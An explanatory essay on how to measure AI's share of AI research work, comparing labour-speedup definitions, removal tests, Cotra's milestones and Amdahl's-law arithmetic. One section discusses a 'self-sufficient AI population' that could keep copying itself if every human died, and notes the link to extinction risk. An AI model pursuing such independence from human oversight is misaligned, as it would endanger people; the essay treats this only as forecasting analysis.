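# What it means for an AI to do research work: replacing people or speeding them up

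## Research work and the different things called a speedup

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that improves AI systems. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. Forecasters watch that part closely because many of them expect AI progress to become much faster once AI can do all of it. People describing how far AI has taken over this work tend to make one of two claims, which are easily confused.

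A hypothetical team of four studies how to train language models more cheaply. They use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, all day. One member says the team could leave and the research would go on. Another says the team works 30 times faster than it would without AI. A removal test would check the first claim by taking the people away, keeping the AIs running and measuring how far output falls. Checking the second claim would require keeping the people and taking away the AI.

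How much an AI speeds up a team and whether the research would continue without the team are different measurements, and an AI can score high on one and low on the other. An AI that writes any program in a minute but can't judge which questions are promising might make the team enormously faster, yet the research would still stop when the team left. The research would continue without the team if an AI could run the whole project alone, but if that AI were slow and very expensive, it would hardly help the team while they were there. The removal test also has different levels. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, for example, distinguishes AIs that could make some progress alone from AIs whose loss would hurt more than the loss of the people.

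### What the work consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes research as a cycle. Researchers think up ideas, such as testing whether a new technique would improve performance or investigating why a model behaves as it does, and decide which to pursue. They then design an experiment, which in this field largely means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Running the experiment is sometimes just a matter of starting a program, but a large one involves spreading the work over many machines, watching for signs of failure, and using rules of thumb and making repairs as problems arise. Finally, they analyse the results, which lead to new ideas.

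Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer breakdown. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and O*NET is the US database that economists use to split occupations into tasks. O*NET is too coarse for this purpose (its first task for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software"), so Epoch AI wrote its own list of over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The running category alone includes watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping publicly available models online.

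Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. At 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are judgements. A deeper worry is that the list describes how people do research. AIs may not need to write a memo of key takeaways if they can inform one another some other way, and they may eventually make progress in ways that no list of human tasks includes.

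AI has become better at some parts of this work than at others. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean). Anthropic reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to choose. Any single speedup figure for a research team therefore averages over activities that AI has changed to very different degrees, some greatly and some hardly at all.

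All of these activities require labour, which is the thinking and typing, whether done by people or AI, and compute, which is the computing power that experiments and training runs use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

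A team can become much faster without its research speeding up as much. If four people design experiments three times as quickly but have the same chips to run them on, the experiments have to wait. A *labour speedup* is a gain in what the staff can do, while a *progress speedup* is a gain in how fast AI improves. The progress speedup is normally smaller, by an amount that depends on how much the research depends on compute.

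Two speedup estimates that seem to contradict each other can both be true if they measure different things. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that coding agents had probably more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Anthropic had said that the pace of its AI progress was well short of doubling. Kwa's explanation is that his figure probably covers labour, while Anthropic's covers labour and compute together.

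### Labour speedup as a point of indifference

The most careful quantitative definition of a labour speedup comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He set it out in an April 2026 essay, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, because Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from a staff survey without making clear what the figure meant. "Mythos" is Claude Mythos Preview, the model the staff had been using.

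Greenblatt asks the company to imagine giving up all AI assistance in exchange for its technical employees doing four hours of work in every hour, at their usual quality and without burning out. The gain covers meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. If the company would be indifferent between this trade and its present situation, its AI gives it a labour speedup of 4. The speedup is lower than 4 if the company would prefer the trade, and higher if it would refuse. Greenblatt calls this "serial labor acceleration", serial because the same people work faster and none are added.

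Nobody can carry out the trade, so a labour speedup is always an estimate. One advantage is that the company only has to compare the worth of two whole situations, whichever tasks the AI helps with and however much the staff's work has changed. The comparison also needs no theory of how compute limits research, because the chips for experiments stay the same on both sides. Greenblatt gave this as a reason for preferring the measure in an earlier essay, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (December 2024). People disagree about how much compute holds research back and how much AI progress comes simply from bigger training runs, and he wanted a way to describe what an AI can do that avoided most of those disputes.

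### Four quantities under one name

Company documents and the press usually use the phrase "productivity uplift", and Greenblatt lists four things that it might mean. One is the labour speedup. Another is *parallel labour*, the factor by which the company would have to grow to be equally well off without AI, if the people it added had the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of its affairs. The third is the *speedup on current work*, which is how many times longer it would have taken the staff, without AI, to do exactly what they did last week. The last is the *fraction of work done by AIs*, for which people often use the share of code written by AI as a proxy.

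The team of four can have a different speedup on each of these measures. Before AI, they worked a combined 160 hours a week, 80 on code and 80 on everything else. If a unit is what one person does unaided in an hour, they produced 80 units of code and 80 of other work. Suppose that a week's research is worth the square root of the code multiplied by the other work. METR (2026) uses a rule of this form in a note on measuring productivity. It reflects that research needs both kinds of work, since doubling both doubles the value, while doubling the code alone adds only about 41%. The week before AI is worth √(80 × 80) = 80.

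Now agents make coding nine times faster but don't speed up the other work. Splitting the hours evenly is still best under the square-root rule, so the team produces 720 units of code and 80 of other work. The agents write 684 units of the code. The people write the other 36 by hand, in 36 hours, and spend their remaining 44 coding hours instructing agents and reading their output. The week is now worth √(720 × 80) = 240.

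| Quantity | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Labour speedup | Unaided people at triple speed produce 240 of each kind, worth 240 | 3 |
| Parallel labour | If output grows with the square root of headcount, tripling it takes 36 people | 9 |
| Speedup on current work | 720 + 80 = 800 unaided hours, done in 160 | 5 |
| Fraction done by AI | 684 of 720 units of code | 95% |

A press release could truthfully say that AI had made this team three, five or nine times as productive. It could also say that AI writes 95% of the team's code, and a reader might infer that each person now does the work of twenty.

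Parallel labour gives the largest multiple because adding people is a poor substitute for speeding them up. The score of 9 depends on the assumed square root, but the direction is hard to dispute. Epoch AI gives the example of a robot factory trying to produce each robot faster or more cheaply. However many engineers join, productivity will not have doubled ten minutes later, because somebody has to find an improvement, put it in place and test it, then repeat the process several times. The same limit applies to research wherever one experiment must finish before anyone knows what the next should be. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, but for the same reason that count alone is weak evidence of how much faster the company moves.

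The speedup on current work is also too high because it compares the time last week's work took with the time it would have taken without AI, when nobody would have chosen to do that work. The team would never have written 720 units of code by hand. METR's note describes the general pattern. The time saved on the tasks people used to do gives the lowest figure, since it leaves out the gain from shifting to work that AI has made faster. The time saved on the tasks they do now gives the highest, and the gain in value lies between the two. For the team of four, the old week's work would now take about 89 hours, a speedup of 1.8, compared with a gain in value of 3 and a speedup of 5 on current work. This order holds as long as people know where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly, but METR warns that in practice they may do neither.

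The gap grows as AI gets better, because some tasks that used to be impractical come to require almost no effort. METR's staff call a job that someone does only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". Anthropic describes what may be a real example. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Doing four years of labour in a month or less is a very large speedup on current work. But Anthropic cites the fixes as work that would not have happened otherwise, which suggests that the company had not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

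Measured speedups for current work also vary widely. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only tasks for which the staff chose to use an AI agent, so they don't measure the speedup over a whole working week.

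Fractions are the hardest to interpret because they depend on what is being counted. The agents in the example write 95% of the code. They do about 86% of the week's work measured in unaided hours (684 of 800), but they take over only 76 of the 160 hours in the old week, or a little under half. Greenblatt had the same difficulty when he examined a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from October 2025, he judged that 90% was roughly right for some teams. Across the company, he put the share nearer 50% for merged code (code that had entered the shared codebase), and closer to 90% if scripts that were run once and thrown away were also counted. He guessed that even a true 90% would make engineers less than twice as productive.

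One reader replied that this could hold only if the quality of the merged code had collapsed, and that anything below fourfold would have been a surprise. The example shows that quality need not fall. All the team's code is as good as before and AI writes 95% of it, but the labour speedup is 3 because code is only half of what research needs and each further unit of it adds less. Kwa's calculation for Anthropic has the same structure. The company reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per person. If coding used to take half their time and the new code is as good as the old, the square-root rule gives a speedup of about 2.8.

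A better-designed fraction measures how much of the work AI leads. Anthropic began publishing one in September 2026, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Mint reports that in August Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. AI did at least large chunks of the task in more than 90% of the work, and worked fully autonomously in none of it. This measure comes closer to the removal test than any of the speedups because it records where a person is still in charge, but it doesn't show how much faster the work went.

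Labour speedup is the best of the four measures for most purposes, but one reader of the Redwood Research essay pointed out a drawback. The reader considered current work and fractions nearly useless because they ignore how AI changes what a company does, and considered labour speedup and parallel labour better but still "not ideal". Writing code by hand would still take sped-up people a lot of time relative to their other tasks, so they would write less code and do more of everything else than a team with AI. In the example, the sped-up team produces 240 units of code and 240 of other work, while the team with AI produces 720 and 80. The two weeks are equal only under the formula used in the example. In a real company, somebody has to judge whether the extra code is worth the loss of other work, and two well-informed employees may disagree.

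### Where the definition strains

The "no AI assistance" in the bargain needs a definition, because search engines and code editors had AI in them long before anyone spoke of AI researchers. Greenblatt defines it by fixing a date. In December 2024 he compared the company with one that had only the AI systems publicly available in January 2023; in April 2026 he allowed either no AI or "only 2020 AIs". A fixed date also keeps the baseline from moving forward each year. If a company's labour speedup goes from 2 to 3 in a year, a comparison with the previous year shows only 1.5, and a series of such modest figures could hide a very large total. The drawback is that fewer and fewer people can say from experience what a week without AI would be like, and METR finds that studies which ask people to work without it are getting more expensive to run.

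Money raises a similar problem, because an AI might manage a piece of research only if the company spends an absurd amount on inference, the compute needed to run a model after its training. In 2024 Greenblatt therefore limited the company's spending on running its AIs to the amount it pays in salaries. He also allowed it a reasonable time, such as six months, to fit a new model into its work. In the comments, one reader agreed that a definition has to mention resources. Another thought the cap would seldom affect for long whether an AI meets the definition, because what an AI can do only at absurd expense soon becomes affordable with the next models.

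Salaries are still an unstable measure. While revising a related definition, Greenblatt noted that once AIs outperform experts, employers will pay less for experts and more for chips until they are nearly indifferent between the two. He suggested holding wages and compute prices at the levels implied by earlier trends. His 2026 version has no explicit cap. It takes the company's current situation as given, whatever the AI costs, which makes the question easier to answer but makes companies harder to compare.

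The most damaging objection concerns the use of AI in training. Companies train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, partly by having other AIs generate data and grade attempted answers. A commenter on the 2024 essay asked what would happen if a company's staff thought twice as fast but could not use earlier AIs for this work. The company might be unable to build reasoning models at all on the same budget. If so, the fairly ordinary model that did the grading would already count as more than doubling the company's labour, which is clearly not what anyone means by the phrase.

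Greenblatt accepted the point and narrowed the definition, saying he meant only work that employees might do or would typically do. He noted that, taken literally, AI generating data and grading answers includes all of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model makes many attempts and learns from their scores. He conceded that the restriction made the definition less precise. As an alternative, he offered a narrower measure, the speedup of research engineering alone, which controlled trials could in principle test.

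When he counted Anthropic's code a year later, he excluded mass-produced training material and code that AIs produce during reinforcement learning. He included a training environment that an AI developed if an employee might plausibly have built it.

The commenter saw that the narrowed definition could also err in the other direction. An AI might be mediocre at researchers' usual work but superb at producing training environments by the thousand, and those environments might make the next models far better. It would score below 2 even though it had set off the acceleration the measure is meant to detect. The commenter thought this unlikely in the short term. The exchange also produced a fix, a threshold that is met if either AI doubles the productivity of the kind of labour people would otherwise do or AI progress as a whole runs more than 1.5 times as fast. The second condition brings back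 the arguments about compute that the labour speedup was meant to avoid. That seems acceptable, since a measure tied to human tasks misses progress from tasks no human ever had.

The bargain of giving up AI in exchange for faster people is informative only while people still contribute something. Greenblatt uses a separate category for AIs that outdo the best experts at virtually everything a person can do from a computer, more quickly and at a tolerable cost. He wrote that human help would no longer be relevant once such systems exist. He guessed that they might give a labour speedup of more than 30, but called the figure very unclear because it would depend on their cost, their speed and how far research can proceed in parallel.

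## Thought experiments: would research continue without people?

Unlike Greenblatt's bargain, a trade in which a company loses its people and keeps its AI is informative even when the people no longer contribute anything. Cotra built a set of milestones around this trade in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), an essay in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits on the future of AI.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

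Cotra begins with farming. Farmers have far more machinery than they had in 1000 AD, but if nobody could do farm work, the ploughs, seed drills and combine harvesters would sit idle and everyone would starve. The same has always been true in every major sector of the economy, where output would fall to zero without people.

She uses *adequacy* for the first point at which losing the people would slow the work by less than 100%. The AIs can then just about keep the work going by themselves, but losing the people would still be a disaster. *Parity* comes when losing the AIs would slow the work more than losing the people would, though people may still be better at many important subtasks. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left, because dealing with them and paying them uses more resources than they add.

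Let *B* be what people and AIs produce together in a month, *P* what the people would produce without AI, and *A* what the AIs would produce without people. Adequacy means *A* > 0, parity means *A* > *P*, and supremacy means *A* > *B*.

Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants, giving six milestones. When she wrote, she didn't think AI research had reached even adequacy, though she said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it had. She expected that if giant teams of agents replaced everyone, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. Such judgements go out of date quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), she found that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January were already much too conservative.

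Those January forecasts, also in Planned Obsolescence, contain an earlier version of the test. Cotra imagined the leading AI company firing all its technical staff. If its progress on relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25%, she would count AI R&D as fully automated. In the notation above, *A* must be more than three quarters of *B*. Even with AI R&D fully automated in this sense, Cotra pictured researchers setting broad goals, such as finding training methods that learn from less data, while thousands of agents ran dozens of experiments on their own.

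She later described this threshold as somewhat beyond parity. That is a reasonable expectation about how AI will develop, but it doesn't follow from the definitions. Suppose a shortage of chips limits almost everything a laboratory does. People and AIs together produce 100 units of progress, while the AIs alone would produce 80 and the people alone 90. Firing the people would reduce progress by only 20%, so the laboratory meets the 25% definition, but it would still rather lose the AIs than the people.

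Cotra illustrates supremacy with chess, where anyone who wants the most wins per dollar should use a computer alone, because a human partner can at best agree with all its moves. Correspondence chess partly tests this claim, since its rules allow players to consult chess programs. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) reports that in 2017 he could still beat the reigning Russian champion with a new twelfth move whose strength both people and programs had missed. But when he won the 32nd world championship, he had only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

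Edwards's account supports a weaker claim than Cotra's. The human contribution has shrunk almost to nothing, but if nearly every game between strong teams is a draw, a team would probably also draw with a computer playing alone. The person makes the team worse mainly because they have to be paid. AI could reach supremacy in research in the same way, if people's wages came to exceed the value of their advice while that advice was still harmless or even slightly useful.

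### Why the two losses need not add up to 100%

Even if AI accounts for 90% of a team's output, the team could lose far more than 10% without its people. Cotra's farming example illustrates this. If farmers had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. If the machines had to run without the farmers, yields would fall by 100%, so the two losses would add up to more than 190%.

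The losses can add up to more than 100% because a tonne of wheat that needs both a tractor and a driver is lost in both experiments. People and machines are complements here, meaning that each makes the other more useful. Where they are substitutes, and either can do the other's job, the losses can add up to less than 100%. An office with two receptionists and few calls loses nothing if either of them goes home. In the laboratory that is short of chips, the losses are 20% and 10%.

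AI research probably contains both kinds of work. An agent and an engineer can often write the same program. But if only the engineer can tell whether the program answers a worthwhile question, losing either one could stop the project.

### Speed without replacement, and replacement without speed

A labour speedup depends on *B* and on what the people could do alone (*P*), while the removal test depends on *B* and on what the AIs could do alone (*A*), so neither result can be worked out from the other.

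Farm machinery multiplied output per worker more than tenfold, but it still produces nothing without workers. The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects robots to follow the same course for a long time. In a debate with Cotra (*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*), he predicted that companies would automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest and scale up production. For example, a fixed robot would do the factory work while someone brought it parts. Output could grow very large, within the limit given by Amdahl's law, but production would still stop without the person.

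For an AI to replace researchers without speeding up research, it would have to match them in skill, speed and cost. A company could then replace its 100 researchers with 100 of these AIs, but it would gain nothing, because its research would continue at the same pace and cost the same.

The company might instead keep its people and spend the same amount on AIs, which Greenblatt's 2024 definition of a labour speedup allows, giving it the equivalent of 200 researchers. If output grows with the square root of headcount, as it did for the team of four, the labour speedup is about 1.4. Dismissing the people would cut output by 29%, so the company would fail Cotra's 25% test even though its AIs can do everything its researchers can. It would pass easily if it could spend the saved salaries on another 100 AIs, but her definition doesn't specify whether that is allowed.

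If AIs could replace researchers without speeding up research much, that situation would probably not last long. A company can copy an AI without recruiting or training anyone, and if the AI becomes ten times cheaper, the company can run ten times as many. Once the AIs alone produce far more than the people alone could, the speedup must also be large, because the company would get all that output even if its staff did nothing. The two measures can therefore differ most while AIs are roughly as productive as people, or much better at only part of the work.

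| | Work stops without people | Work continues without people |
|---|---|---|
| **Large speedup** | Farm machinery | An AI that runs whole research projects better, faster and more cheaply than the staff |
| **Little or no speedup** | A code editor that finishes the odd line | An AI equal to a researcher in skill, speed and cost, hired in the researcher's place |

Forecasters had run into this distinction before agents were very useful. *AI Timelines*, a written debate that Habryka organised in 2023, brought together Cotra and two other forecasters. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, thought his team could go about ten times faster with a remote AI engineer that thought at ten times human speed. Cotra replied that a system that appeared to be doing an engineer's work would not give the full tenfold gain at first. She expected the gain to come eventually, after companies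 had integrated such systems and adapted their work to them, so an AI that could already do an engineer's tasks might barely speed up an organisation for some time.

### Stricter definitions of obsolescence

The removal test covers one kind of work. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt defines a much broader category, *top-human-expert-dominating AI*, for systems that outdo the best experts at virtually all remote work. Such a system must be at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much. The experts in the comparison may use only the AI systems available by January 2023. Otherwise an expert could match the new AI by deferring to it on everything.

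An AI must be highly skilled to meet this definition, but it can be expensive. An AI that does each task in half the time at five times the price would qualify, but a company with a fixed budget could afford only a fifth as many tasks. Unless the work was much better, replacing the staff would slow the company down. An AI could also take over AI research without meeting the definition. In a later comment, Greenblatt said that fully automating AI R&D probably requires less capability, because an AI that beats experts at everything must first overcome all its weaknesses relative to people, including in vision.

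Cotra uses the same term in her January forecasts, but she requires comparable time and cost in any domain. To qualify, an AI would have to be better at physics than Einstein and better at statecraft than Kissinger.

*AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, turned the idea into a test based on jobs. The AI gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, after which it must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, as long as it can do any tenth of them on half the country's AI compute. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt worried that this test was weaker than the group intended, and said he would also require the AI to beat top experts in any reasonably important field of research that they can do remotely. Without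 that requirement, an AI could pass the test even if it couldn't do most scientists' jobs.

The same group's coding milestone, the Automated Coder, is easier to reach than its name suggests. The AI must be able to replace a project's entire coding staff, but it only has to match what the coders would do without AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is Cotra's parity, applied to coding. If engineers produce three times as much code with AI as without it, the company could lose its engineers, see coding output fall by two thirds, and still have an Automated Coder. The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, also covers research taste, which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The AI must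 do this as well as a staff in which everyone was as skilled as the project's top researcher.

Under all these definitions, people still run the power stations. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone in Planned Obsolescence that requires no human support. A *self-sufficient AI population* is a set of AI systems, with the chips, robots and factories they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the AIs might make room for more copies by using their existing chips more efficiently. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, build data centres, find new sources of power and repair everything as it wore out. They would also need new science to get around shortages.

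A population of AIs could fail this test without lacking any ability. If people had kept the job of building and maintaining power plants, there might be too few robots to take over when those people died. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment a strength of the definition. She expects companies to automate their own supply chains as soon as they can, and thinks that anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about something important. Unlike tests of research, the milestone also bears directly on the risk of human extinction, because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too.

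Self-sufficiency is too strict a test of whether research would continue. An AI could make every scientific decision at a company for years while electricians kept its data centres running.

### Problems with the removal test

No company removes its researchers just to see whether its AIs can continue without them. A company whose AIs had just become adequate would have no reason to, since research would become much slower, and Cotra concedes that adequacy could therefore go unnoticed. Parity could too, because a company with both people and AIs does better by keeping both. Supremacy is the only one of the three that a company might discover by cutting researchers to save money.

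Past losses of scientists and equipment provide a partial test of whether research would continue without people. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany with the damage Allied bombing did to science's physical capital. Losing 10% of the human capital reduced scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of the physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and science recovered. Researchers were evidently harder to replace than buildings and equipment. But losing a tenth of the staff is very different from losing all of them, because those who remain can take over some of the work, and the equipment of the time could not do research on its own.

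The result would also depend on how long the AIs had to reorganise. Cotra's main guess is that research would stop within weeks. She also allows that tens of thousands of agents, producing huge amounts of terrible code, might advance the field a little over years, and both could be true of the same AIs. A measurement taken too early might overstate what the AIs could do alone, because experiments that people had designed would still be running and producing results.

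Lee gives a reason why reorganising could take very long. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things that nobody wrote down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. A removal test that gives no warning rules out training the AIs before the workers leave, and one that lasts only a month leaves little time for trial and error afterwards.

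Published definitions allow different amounts of time. Greenblatt allows six months for a labour speedup, the AI Futures Project allows three months for its expert-level AI, and the definition of self-sufficiency, in which everyone dies at once, allows none. The same AI could therefore score quite differently depending on the time allowed.

The 25% threshold is another weak point, which Cotra calls "pretty arbitrary". Greenblatt puts full automation at a slowdown of about 5% without people. He also restates parity using a fixed baseline, as the point when a company would do better to fire everyone working in a field than to go back to the AI of 2020. The choice of threshold made little difference to his forecast. He gave AI research a 30% chance of reaching parity by the end of 2028 and perhaps a 26% chance of reaching full automation. The threshold would matter much more to someone who expected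 a long period in which AIs did most of the research but people still accounted for a tenth or a fifth of its pace.

A definition must also specify who is removed. Cotra's January version removes one company's technical staff, but the company might keep up for a while by copying what its rivals publish, or by relying on a manager who used to be an engineer. Greenblatt rules out the second possibility by including everyone at the company who can program or has done machine learning research among those removed.

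A more practical test would measure how many people are still needed, rather than removing everyone. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed how many people an AI population needs, and whether those people must be specialists or could follow instructions through an earpiece. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, and wanted someone to track the number as it fell. A company could similarly find out how few people, working how many hours, would keep its research at its present pace.

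A project that has lost nearly all its human labour may still depend heavily on the few hours that remain. Greenblatt left agents to work on very large software projects and found that they often made mistakes that would be obvious to someone who had barely followed the work. He expected that 15 minutes of advice from a person every day or so would help a lot.

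## The arithmetic of a 30-fold speedup

For research to go 30 times faster, people can keep doing only about 3% of their old work themselves, or roughly fifteen minutes' worth from an eight-hour day. That figure comes from Amdahl's law, a 1967 formula that originally described computers with many processors.

### From automated share to speedup

Take a piece of research that used to occupy people for one unit of time. An AI now does a share *p* of it, measured by the hours that share took before AI, and does it *s* times as fast. People do the rest at their old speed. Their part still takes 1 − *p* and the AI's part takes *p*/*s*. The speedup *S* is the old time divided by the sum of the two:

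*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025) gives the example of a worker who can hand half of a job to AI. If AI makes that half go ten times faster, the whole job goes 1.8 times faster, and even a 1,000-fold speedup of that half makes the whole job go just under twice as fast. The people's part still takes as long as before, so however fast the AI becomes, the overall speedup *S* stays below 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the job handed to AI.

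*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who work with AI agents. The agents correspond to the processors, and people must do whatever is new about the task themselves. Extra agents don't help with that part, since a person has to think it through one step at a time. In this model, better agents reduce the human effort per unit of work, but a project twice as large still takes twice as much human effort.

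Solving the formula for *p* gives the share that AI must take over to reach a given speedup:

*p* = (1 − 1/*S*) / (1 − 1/*s*)

| Speedup | What an old eight-hour day now takes | Share needed if AI is instant | If AI is 100 times faster | If AI is 30 times faster | If AI is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 hours | 50% | 50.5% | 51.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 66.7% | 67.3% | 69.0% | 74.1% |
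| 10 | 48 minutes | 90% | 90.9% | 93.1% | 100% |
| 30 | 16 minutes | 96.7% | 97.6% | 100% | Impossible |

For a 30-fold speedup, work that used to fill an eight-hour day must take 16 minutes. If the AI works instantly, people can spend all 16 minutes on the parts it can't do. If it is 100 times as fast as people, its part takes nearly 5 minutes and leaves them about 11. If it is only 30 times as fast, it has to do all the work.

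People would still work a full day. Suppose a researcher used to spend 16 minutes a day deciding what to try next and the rest of the day trying it. With an instant AI, the researcher would spend the whole day making those decisions, 30 of them in a row. The formula holds only if the thirtieth decision is as quick and as good as the first.

Time spent instructing the AI and checking its work counts too. If people can do something else while an agent runs, its running time may not take up any of theirs, but they still have to write the request, answer the agent's questions and decide whether to trust the result. At a 30-fold speedup, work that used to take a month (20 working days) has to fit into 5 hours and 20 minutes of a person's time, including these steps and everything the AI can't do. The transcripts of METR's own staff suggested time savings of at most about 13-fold on tasks they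 had chosen to give to agents. Someone who saved that much on every task would be only about 13 times as fast, even after handing over the entire job.

Physical work also limits *s*. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates that even the most capable AI it considers could speed up cognitive tasks, such as interpreting results, by at most about 100 times, and physical tasks by about 25 times. An entirely physical project therefore could not go 30 times faster. If half the old hours were physical and half cognitive, the limit would be 40-fold, and a 30-fold speedup would leave people about 4 minutes of their old day. The paper treats both figures as upper limits that real projects might well not reach.

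The formula works much better for estimating the automated share from the speedup than the other way round. If AI does its share instantly, a 20-fold speedup means that people keep 5% of the old work, and a 40-fold speedup means that they keep 2.5%. AI does nearly all of the old work in both cases, so a rough figure for the speedup is good enough to estimate the share. But an automated share of 95.7% gives a 23-fold speedup, and one of 97.7% gives a 43-fold speedup. Nobody can measure research hours to within a percentage point, so nobody could calculate a speedup of this size from a survey of which work AI has taken over.

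### The claim about 30-fold speedups, and an exception

Some AI safety researchers think that speeding up R&D 30-fold would probably require AIs that do nearly all key research tasks on their own. They say machine-learning research might be an exception, because making it extremely fast and cheap to turn high-level ideas into implemented experiments might be enough to speed it up 30-fold.

The arithmetic supports the general claim as long as "nearly all" refers to hours. In the exceptional case, people would still come up with the ideas, so a 30-fold speedup would be possible only if the ideas took very little of their time. If implementation became instant, everything else could take at most 3.3% of the old hours, or 1 hour and 20 minutes of a 40-hour week. If implementation became 100 times faster, the limit would be a little under an hour a week.

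Interviews with AI researchers give some idea of whether this is realistic. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight researchers about their work. All eight said that engineering and debugging were important and took a lot of time. Six stressed the importance of planning and creating hypotheses, though their descriptions suggested that these took less time. One said that the initial choice of topic determines the direction of the rest of the project.

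The exception depends on this pattern, but the interviews don't show that it is strong enough. Owen gives no figure for the hours that ideas take, explaining that it is unclear how to specify one because researchers also form hypotheses while designing experiments and reading other people's work. "Relatively little time" could mean 3% or 20%. At 20%, instant implementation would make research only five times faster.

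Researchers would also have work left besides coming up with ideas. Somebody has to interpret the results of each experiment, and Owen's full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), classes this as one of the hardest parts to automate, along with high-level planning. Seven of the eight researchers mentioned studying other work, and six said communication was important, mostly informal collaboration within a project. If AI took over only the path from idea to experiment, all of this would have to fit into the same 80 minutes a week.

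Two of the eight expected something very like the exception within five years, with agents implementing code and experiments from a researcher's description in ordinary language. Judging by how they said they spent their time, this could automate half or more of their current work. Automating half gives a speedup of at most 2. A third researcher, asked about an agent that could carry out a well-defined experiment (replacing one component of a language model with one that needs less compute, then retraining and testing the model), thought it would automate 60% of their time, which gives at most 2.5. Interviews with eight people in 2024 aren't enough to establish an average, but these estimates are far below 97%.

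Automating implementation may also save less than the hours it used to take. One researcher described asking an agent to test a method from a paper. If the agent reports failure, the researcher doesn't know whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. All four who discussed reliability said that people would have to inspect the work of an unreliable AI, and that slow inspection might cancel the benefit. Another researcher thought that writing code for something nobody had done before was part of the research, because it forces a researcher to notice every decision and remember it when something goes wrong later. If that is true, some of the hours recorded as implementation were spent on thinking, and researchers would have to find other time for it.

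Commenters on Newman's essay disagreed about the same quantity, though not in these terms. One divided a company's research labour into routine software engineering, harder systems design, new ideas, and decisions about which ideas to bet on. They accepted that AI engineers might double the productivity of this labour, but not that they could multiply it by ten, because all the work would still have to wait for senior researchers to think and talk to one another. By Amdahl's law, this thinking and talking takes up half of the time that matters if the limit on the speedup is 2, and a tenth if the limit is 10.

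An opponent replied that engineering was most of the labour. The opponent had spoken to people with relevant experience, and most of them said that research taste was fairly common and that fast execution mattered about as much or more. But "most of the labour" could mean 60%, 90% or 97%, and only the last would allow a 30-fold speedup.

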